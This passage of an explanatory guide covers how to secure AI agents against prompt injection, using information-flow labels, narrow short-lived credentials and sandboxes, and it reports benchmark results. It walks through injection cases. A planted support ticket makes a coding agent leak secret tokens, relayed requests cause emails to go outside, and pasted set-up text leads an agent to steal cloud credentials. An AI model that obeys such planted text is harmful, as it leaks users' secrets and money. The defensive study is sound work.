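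*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model keep choosing its next step as results come in. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. Anything derived from several sources is labeled as readable only by people who may read all of them. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each consequential action, a policy engine checks the labels against fixed rules and allows or blocks the action.

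On its own, this would stop many tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. As soon as the model reads one email from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted and the engine blocks it from sending anything. FIDES therefore stores such an email in a variable that the main model can pass on but not read. As in CaMeL, a quarantined model without tools can work on the contents. But FIDES hides data only when reading it would change the context's label, so the main model still sees trusted results directly and can adapt to them.

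When the main model needs to know something about the hidden text, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES can then relax the label on the answer because a yes or no can't contain an instruction, although an attacker might still turn a no into a yes.

### What the tests measured

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat settings with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and it blocked every attack of the kinds it is designed to stop. It used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text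 by which model providers charge.

FIDES also stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. Costa and colleagues found that it completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, by an average of 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, another OpenAI model. With the policy checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% relative to the basic agent, and practical attacks succeeded. So the protection comes from the policies, and hiding data mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under them. These percentages don't show whether FIDES or CaMeL is better, because FIDES was compared with a restricted agent and CaMeL with an undefended one.

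For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under one coordinator and ran 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. They used no data policies, so the results measure only how well a fixed plan protects against attacks. The last column of the table shows a version they designed for groups of agents.

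| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL adapted for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these tests show no security benefit from adding it. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness.

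Defences that did well against fixed attacks have failed against attacks adapted to them. Willison describes a 2025 study in which 14 researchers tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on the model, or on filters around it, to recognise or resist an attack. Whether fixed rules outside the model would hold up better was an open question.

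In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of one defence of this second type, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules for the task at hand. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated everything three times.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
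|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted Progent's weak point, the language model that writes the rules and can widen them during a task. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. It did slightly worse than the standard attack, possibly because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test covered only one hand-written attack on one weak model. The researchers did not try an attack using only actions the rules already permit, which is the obvious way around such a defence. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own tools on this approach.

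*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from the same month, tested ten defences and five models against an automated attacker that rewrites its text after seeing only whether each attempt worked. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the automated attacker succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. PIGuard, a filter built to spot injections, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the automated attacker's.

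Together, these results give some reason to trust rules outside the model more than filters, but they don't show that CaMeL or FIDES would withstand an attacker who had studied them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which leak information through how a program behaves, such as whether it stops with an error.

### When the next step depends on what a page says

Separation works best when the agent's steps don't depend on the data it reads, as when it sends Bob a document. Costa and colleagues contrast this with a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the agent can't know what to do until it has read the list. If strangers can add items to that list, the user has asked the agent to follow their instructions.

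Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on requests of this kind, where the user lets the content decide what the agent does, than on requests that specify the action, even if the agent has to look up the details. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in which some of the instructions an agent encounters are helpful, found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on other benchmarks did poorly.

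A fixed plan can also rule out useful changes to the plan. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. It finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. They suggest judging such a change by where the text that prompted it came from and how far the change moves the agent from its task. CaMeL would allow the extra step only if the original program had provided for it.

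This inflexibility makes agents fail at some ordinary tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacker present, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. In some, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program carried on. Better models seem to write better plans, so the drop may keep shrinking, but it can't disappear for tasks that nobody could plan in advance.

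Developers can add branches to the plan to cover more possibilities, but then an attacker can try to influence which branch the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and showed that false visual cues, such as a fake button, could push an agent into a harmful step that its plan allowed. A defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives each branch its own list of permitted destinations, tools and values. If the plan needs a critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, the agent asks the user for it before starting.

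### Wrong values in permitted actions

A fixed plan does not guarantee correct data. Suppose the small firm asks its agent to pay a regular supplier's monthly invoice, and a forged invoice arrives with a different account number. The agent follows its plan by reading the invoice, extracting the number and paying that account. A policy that allows payments only to accounts the firm has used before would block the payment, but the firm has to write that policy and update it whenever a supplier changes banks. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this work falls on users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with such policies himself.

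CaMeL does not try to prevent the harm done when a person reads false information in the agent's output and acts on it. For example, a planted document may lead the quarantined model to write that a supplier is in good financial health, and the owner may sign a contract because of it, even though the agent has taken no forbidden action.

### When someone joins the parts again

An agent can also undo the separation by passing text to another agent. In one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents (a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent) with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database could not influence the first two agents, because their planners never saw it. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also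 emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every attack that beat CaMeL in their larger test worked this way. An adapted version of CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and refusing any instruction that contains a tool's output.

People do the same thing by hand when they paste a paragraph from a web page into a request. CaMeL and FIDES both trust whatever the user types, so the stranger's text becomes a trusted instruction. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES also trusts any data that a developer forgets to label.

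Users may also create dangerous combinations for convenience. Many agents now let them connect tools from different suppliers, and each tool may be reasonable by itself. Willison points out that vendors can't protect people who assemble the trifecta this way, and that design patterns and CaMeL don't help them either, because those are methods for developers. In the small firm, an employee tired of copying order details from suppliers' emails might give the buying agent access to the mailbox. A stranger's email could then once again influence what the agent buys with the company card, so the firm should restrict who can connect new tools and recheck the sources and sinks each time someone does.

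## Giving the agent narrow, short-lived credentials

An agent with a single job often holds a credential that gives it far more access than the job requires. The small firm's assistant may only need to read incoming orders, but if it uses an employee's ordinary login, it can also delete mail, open the shared files and write to customers. A narrower credential lowers the worst-case loss and still lets the assistant read the orders.

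Most agents hold tokens rather than passwords. A token is a string of characters that software sends with each request to prove it has permission. Services usually accept a token from whoever presents it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. OAuth, the most widely used system for issuing tokens, lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. Each OAuth token has a scope, which lists the actions and data it allows. The service checks the scope on every request, so planted text can't widen it.

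### Five ways to narrow a token

| Narrowed by | Broad version | Narrow version | What a hijacked assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, send and delete mail | Read mail | Send or delete anything |
| Object | The whole mailbox | Mail with the label "Orders" | Read password-reset messages |
| Recipient service | Every service the firm uses | The mail service | Open the shared files |
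| Time | Until someone cancels it | Ten minutes | Keep using it all weekend |
| Task | Pay any supplier any amount | Pay $240 to one named supplier | Pay anyone else |

Services differ in how narrowly a deployer can limit the resources a credential covers. Some can restrict a token to one code repository or to certain rows of a database.

A token should work only with the service it was meant for, because otherwise any service that receives it could use it somewhere else. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires each tool server to check that a token was meant for that server and forbids servers from passing tokens on to other services.

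Narrowing by task is the hardest, because ordinary scopes describe kinds of action. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth can grant the right to make transfers, but not the right to transfer $100 to Bob. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. On that site, the agent should be able only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. But by then it has read text from strangers, which could influence whatever program works out the new permissions. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safe, but would lose useful context.

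### From a broad login to a ten-minute token

Suppose the agent must read new orders for an employee whose login gives access to the firm's mail, files and calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a procedure that the software around the agent can use to swap that login for a narrower credential.

1. The employee logs in, and the software stores the resulting token where the agent can't read it.
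2. When the task starts, the software sends that token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies the agent, the address of the mail service, and the scope it wants, which is reading mail.
3. The server checks the identity of the software making the request and whether the firm's policy lets this agent read this employee's mail.
4. The server returns a new token and its lifetime, here ten minutes. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts one minute.
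5. The agent's mail tool presents the new token. The mail service allows only reading, and after ten minutes it refuses the token altogether.

The exchange does not cancel the original login token, so anyone who obtains that token still has all of its access. Requesting one token for several services is also risky, because each requested scope applies at every service. If an agent needs only to read mail and write files, a combined request gives it a token that can read and write both. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

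Short lifetimes give less protection against a hijacked agent than they seem to. At two emails a second, an agent with a ten-minute token can read 1,200 of the firm's 40,000 messages. If the software automatically renews the token, the agent can read the rest, so the deployer has to end renewals when the task ends. Expiry is more useful against someone who has copied a token, because it works even if nobody notices the theft, whereas revoking a credential requires someone to act.

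### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program that holds the real credentials and sits between the agent and the services. The agent sends the broker a request with no secret in it. The broker checks whether the agent may make that request, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the result. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a permission system that works this way. Payment tokens similarly let an agent pay without holding the card number.

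An attacker can't persuade an agent to reveal a key it never had. But the broker must attach each credential only to requests going to the service that issued it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could send a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the key to it.

A broker that holds an agent's credentials prevents their theft, but a hijacked agent can still misuse them by asking the broker to delete the mailbox. Noyan's claim in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential absent from its context is therefore too strong when a broker is available. A deployer who uses a broker also needs narrow scopes and checks on each request to limit misuse.

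### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its own rights for them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the settings app, which has permission. The paper also describes a smart home where guests can leave messages but can't unlock the front door. The owner's agent can do both, so a guest who gets the agent to open the door doesn't need the owner's password.

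Checking an agent's credentials can't reveal that it has been tricked, because the credentials are still valid. The system also has to check why the agent is acting or whom the action benefits, and common frameworks for building agents leave that to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of these frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether the values in each call, such as the recipient of a payment, are authorised.

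It helps to give the agent its own identity. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which a service can't tell the agent from its user, from delegation, in which the token names both. With delegation, the firm can give the agent fewer rights than the employee, see in the logs which of them sent a message, and cut off the agent without locking out the employee. However, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft internet standard, notes that existing standards contain the parts needed for delegation but no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a person.

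### A database key that opened everything

In 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how a broad credential can let one planted message cause a serious leak. It built a customer support app with invented data on Supabase, which hosts databases for other companies' apps. Database rules kept customers and support staff out of the sensitive tables, but the developer's coding agent connected through Supabase's MCP server with an administrative key that bypassed those rules.

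The developer asked the agent to show recent support tickets, one of which contained instructions from the attacker. The agent followed them. It used its own permissions to read a table of secret access tokens that the attacker had no right to read, then copied the contents into a reply on the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

A key restricted to the support tables would have stopped this, because the agent could not have read the secrets. A read-only key would have blocked the reply, but the agent could still have leaked the secrets if it had another way to send them out, such as a tool that opens web pages. Restricting which tables the key could read was therefore the safer fix. Christodorescu and colleagues found this pattern in four of the 11 real attacks on agents they studied. They classed all four as violations of least privilege, and all four also involved information flowing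 somewhere it should not have gone.

### Checking every call against the task

Because a service's own scopes rarely match a task, several research systems add a second check between the agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name the permitted tools and the values each may take. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

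In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model therefore proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules so that the agent can post only to that account. The agent then reads a recent email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

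The model that writes the rules could be fooled too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, to check whether a proposed change allows anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect immediately, while changes that widen them need approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already offer. It computes the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan and asks the user for any that are missing. The broker then refuses calls outside those scopes. These limits are coarser than Progent's, since a user who lets the agent send Slack messages usually lets it message anyone in the workspace. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues measured the size of permissions, delays and the number of requests to users, but not how often attacks succeed.

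They also used MiniScope to check connectors, the ready-made links from ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading, but it requested permission for 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail. MiniScope calculated that 32 would have been enough. The vendors may have changed these connectors since 2025, but a deployer can make the same comparison by hand before approving one.

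Ji and colleagues apply mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor programs can relax. Their system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks any path the rules forbid. In the smart home, for example, a rule could forbid any path from a guest's message to the lock. SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and a second benchmark, and it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an older system that puts each tool behind its own isolated model, lowered task success by up to 34%.

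*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses the permissions people already have in an organisation. It allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced the action has the right to take it. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if Ava and Ben each have the right to make it, because both influenced it. If a stranger's email influences a payment from the firm's account, Conflux blocks the payment without determining whether the email was an attack, because the stranger has no right to make the payment.

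Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule prevents anyone from gaining rights through the agent, provided that the software records every influence correctly and checks every action. They don't claim that agents will finish their tasks. The rule could be very restrictive, because it would also block payment of a genuine invoice that a supplier had emailed, unless the firm had given the supplier some right to trigger payments. Their own AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they did not test the rule on harmful actions.

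### Rules written by people and by models

The May 2026 version of Progent allows a direct comparison. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules. For the middle column, the software imitated a careless user by approving every request to widen those rules. ASB, the Agent Security Bench, simulates ten kinds of agent.

| Benchmark | Attack success with no defence | With rules from a model | With rules that people wrote or reviewed |
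|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

People did better, partly because they had information the model lacked. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to spot these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

They also report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Narisetty and colleagues, whose test in the previous section used a small open-weight model as the agent, found a much larger drop in completed tasks. A weaker model may be worse at finding another way to finish after Progent blocks a call. A deployer using a cheap model should measure this drop before relying on the more favorable result.

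*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hand-written rules are error-prone even with tools to check them, and because a model may relax its rules after reading a hostile tool result. Progent's approval step answers the second objection only if the approver sometimes refuses changes.

Models often choose permissions that are too broad. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, commercial models from 2025 found the smallest sufficient set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open-weight models 20–34% of the time. Newer models are better when they can choose from a list. In Xu's *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), six frontier models chose between minimal and larger grants and picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But Xu also scored the grants on four measures of risk, such as how many operations and services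 each opens. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four.

It is probably best for people to set fixed outer limits and for a model to draft narrower rules within them. Progent supports this through general rules that no later rule can override. The small firm could forbid payments to new accounts once, and leave a model to decide which tools each task needs. The timing of the draft also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model reads any text from the repository. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the second agent's permissions must stay under the same ceiling.

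### When a summary replaces the user's words

A system that derives permissions from the user's request has to identify which words the user wrote. This can go wrong in long sessions. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 cases in which the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) automatically compacted a conversation into a summary. In every case, the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it. The summary can contain text from documents and attackers as well as the user's instructions, so a system that treats the latest user message as the user's request may base the agent's permissions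 on an attacker's text.

To measure the effect, they combined such summaries with Progent and had it generate fresh rules for each request. Rules fixed at the start would have avoided the problem, but in sessions with no attack, an agent with fixed rules finished the user's second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 with fresh rules.

In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account number, but contained no instructions. After the compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. With rules based on the summary, Progent would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a second model wrote the rules, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Rules based on the user's own words never allowed it. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act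 on the summary and the rules derived from it, the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Recent models labelled planted instructions as suspicious in nearly every summary that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely labelled plain data. Better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a checker sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove that

chance of accepting a genuine record − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ statistical distance between the two kinds of text

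The distance is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker copies the format of genuine rent notices well enough, the right-hand side is close to 0, and the checker must accept both or refuse both.

Compaction can also remove a restriction. The summary left out the attacker's account number in 410 banking cases, but in 78 of them the new rules still allowed the attacker's transfer. Many of the rules no longer limited who could receive money.

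Fei and colleagues propose giving different text to the agent and to the program that writes its rules. The agent reads the summary, while the rule-writer receives only the user's original messages, which the software tags cryptographically on arrival and carries over unchanged. If a message is missing or altered, the agent can't make any calls. In 40 attacked test runs where the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. When the software also labelled the summary as a tool result, the agent finished 19 of the 40 tasks, about the same as the 18 it finished without the fix. It finished 27 with the full conversation, so compaction accounts for most of the loss.

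OpenAI changed Codex in October 2026 so that its reviewer, a model that judges risky actions, no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Fei and colleagues warn that similar filters can fail if the agent can edit the files that store its conversation. Deployers who can't change an agent's software can start a new session for each payment or other sensitive task and restate the important details.

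### Where narrow credentials fall short

Some services offer no narrow option. Xu examined Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either a scope that allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither scope contains the other, so which one counts as smaller depends on whether the deployer worries more about changed or leaked data. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks Xu constructed had no single smallest grant, compared with about 3% of the Google ones.

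The official risk ratings may not resolve the choice either. Microsoft gives the same rating to two permissions that would each let an agent list and create access grants, but one reaches 355 points in its system and the other 11. A deployer in this position has to decide which harm matters more, or put a broker in front of the service to block the operations the agent doesn't need.

A narrow credential does not stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. An agent that answers customers needs permission to send email, which also lets it send a customer a false invoice. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not prevent harmful calls within a scope the user has granted. Rules on individual values, such as a list of known bank accounts, can catch some of these calls, but they miss any harmful call whose values are all allowed.

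Permissions also tend to accumulate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's July 2026 revision says an agent's software should keep the scopes it has already requested when it asks for more. This avoids repeated requests mid-task, but an agent that starts with little access may end up with a great deal. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker can do with permissions left over from earlier steps. An agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the conversation. After it sent the approved reply, it received a planted delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission ended with the step. It finished the legitimate task in every run.

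The test was tiny, with one small model and a simulated mailbox, and the researchers knew in advance what each step would need. A real system would have to predict that, and would sometimes block a step the user wanted. Yu and colleagues also replayed 12 fixed workflows and found that granting permissions one at a time left as many unused as granting them all at the start, so adding permissions gradually does not prevent unused ones from remaining unless something also removes them.

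A narrow token does little good if the agent can also reach a broader one. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, such servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that the operating system passes to a program. A hijacked agent with a shell may be able to read those settings, along with any saved keys, and use an administrator's key instead of its limited token. Before trusting a token's scope, a deployer should search the machine for other credentials and remove them, or run the agent somewhere that never had them.

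## Running the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It matters most for agents that run code, because an ordinary shell lets them get around the limits of a narrowly scoped access token. The restrictions apply to every program the agent starts, so an agent barred from writing to a folder can't do it with a standard command or with a script it has just written.

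*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of them and the model's own wrong actions to 130, so a sandbox is useful even if nobody attacks the agent. Of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved harm outside the agent's project, such as to system files or personal documents. Confining the agent to its project could have prevented much of that harm, but not the harm in the other 58%. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these shares are only a rough guide.

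### Files and network

File isolation limits which folders an agent can read and change, and network isolation limits which addresses it can contact. Each is weak without the other. Without network isolation, the agent can send out any file it can read. Without file isolation, it can change a program or settings file that later runs with the user's full access, and use that to reach the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, gives both reasons for combining the two.

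Reading and writing need separate rules. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to name them. The list of permitted sites starts empty, so at first commands can't send credentials anywhere. Each site the user approves weakens that protection, so it is safer to block access to the credentials as well.

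Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting instructions into Claude Code. The instructions looked like routine set-up steps, but one told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to trust its user over a web page would not have helped, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft.

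### Four kinds of sandbox

The table lists the main choices, from the weakest and cheapest to the strongest and most expensive.

| Kind | What it shares with the user's computer | Main costs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | The kernel, and every file and program the rules allow | Some tools fail under the restrictions | Claude Code's built-in sandbox, Codex on a laptop |
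| Container | The kernel, and any folders the user connects | Someone has to install the tools again inside it | Development containers for Claude Code and Codex |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user connects | Slower start, more memory | Docker Sandboxes |
| Separate computer | Only what the user sends it or lets it reach over the network | Rent, and moving work back and forth | Claude Code's cloud sessions |

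Programs in a container see their own set of files but share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or a connection. A flaw in that kernel could therefore expose the whole computer. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart from the host. Anthropic's November 2026 guide to isolating Claude Code ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest option. Some containers reduce the risk from sharing a kernel. The Claude chat app, for example, runs code in gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel.

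This ranking assumes that each sandbox gives the agent the same files and network access. A virtual machine with an open network and the user's whole home folder connected protects less than a process sandbox with one folder and no network. In any sandbox, an agent with network access can leak what it can read, and an agent that can write to a project can damage it. A separate computer on the office network can still reach the firm's file server, so it needs network limits too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises against sharing a sandbox between users who must not see each other's data, so a deployer that serves several customers should give each one a separate sandbox.

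Stronger isolation can cut the agent off from things it needs. When OpenAI designed a Windows sandbox for Codex, it considered the disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows, but rejected it because Codex has to work with the developer's own tools and files (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. Any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on staff computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but these logs don't replace live monitoring.

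A process sandbox may cover less than a deployer expects. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, applies only to shell commands. The agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends running the entire program in a container, a virtual machine or a stand-alone version of the sandbox.

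Coding agents also differ in whether they run in a sandbox by default. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex's command-line version and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left it to the user, and OpenCode had none. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. By default, Codex blocks network access for commands and allows writing only in the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

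### Outbound allowlists

Few agents can work with no network at all, so most deployers need an outbound allowlist, which names the addresses a sandboxed agent may contact. A proxy, a program that relays traffic to the internet, usually enforces it. In Claude Code it works like this:

1. The sandbox blocks every direct connection to the internet. Commands can connect only to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
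2. A command asks the proxy to connect to a named site.
3. The proxy refuses if the site is on the blocklist. If the site is on neither list, the proxy refuses or waits for approval, depending on the settings.
4. The proxy looks up the site's numerical address. It refuses if the address leads back to the user's own computer, where other programs may accept requests without a password.
5. If the site passes these checks, the proxy makes the connection and relays the traffic.

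A hijacked agent gains nothing by ignoring the proxy, because direct connections fail. Some legitimate tools, including most database clients, also try to connect directly and fail, and a user may respond by running them outside the sandbox.

The right setting for sites on neither the allowlist nor the blocklist depends on whether someone is available to review them. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a policy that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If an agent runs overnight with nobody there to approve unfamiliar sites, the sandbox should block them.

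An allowlist limits where the agent can connect, but not what it does there. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included them. Those servers also accept file uploads from any customer. An outside report showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the uploads because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a site gives the agent access to every function the site offers, and it now also checks that each request carries the token issued to that session.

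The same problem arises with GitHub, where people can publish code as well as download it. An ordinary proxy can't tell a download from an upload, because encryption hides the content. By default, Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get around this check. A company can instead use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it takes more work to set up and can read everything the agent sends.

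### A sandbox for a coding agent

Suppose the small firm's web developer uses a coding agent to maintain the firm's JavaScript website. The agent has to edit code, install packages, run tests and try out the checkout page with the payment provider's test system, where no real money moves. A reasonable sandbox might look like this.

| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The project folder and a temporary folder | Everything else, and any file in the project that other programs run automatically |
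| Reading | The project and the installed programming tools | The rest of the developer's files, including saved keys and browser data |
| Network | One package server and the payment provider's test system | Everything else |
| Secrets | A placeholder for the test system's key | The key itself, and all other credentials |

The exception within the project folder exists because some files there take effect outside the sandbox. Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, can automatically run small scripts called hooks. A hook written by the agent would run with the developer's full access the next time the developer used Git. The code editor Zed forbids its agent to write to Git's folder for this reason, and Codex makes the folder read-only. Claude Code blocks writes to the hooks and Git's configuration, as well as to its own settings and the files that a shell runs when it starts.

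The public server for JavaScript packages also accepts new packages from anyone with an account, so a hijacked agent could use it to send data out. A stricter firm could run its own copy that only serves downloads. Codex's cloud version avoids the problem by installing packages with the network on, then removing the secrets and running the agent offline unless the user has enabled internet access. A malicious package could still run during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available.

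The key stays outside the sandbox, and the proxy acts as a credential broker. Claude Code supports this by giving commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to sites the developer has named. If the developer names none, the proxy inserts the key in requests to every site on the allowlist, so the firm should name only the payment provider's test system.

An attacker who hijacked this agent could wreck the project folder, which the developer could restore from a copy kept elsewhere. The attacker could also misuse the test system, but that would do the firm little harm. The most serious remaining risk is harmful code in the website itself. The sandbox can't prevent that, because writing the website's code is the agent's job. Someone has to review the changes before publishing them or running them outside the sandbox. Anything else an agent makes for use outside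 the sandbox, such as a spreadsheet with macros, needs the same review.

### The 84% figure

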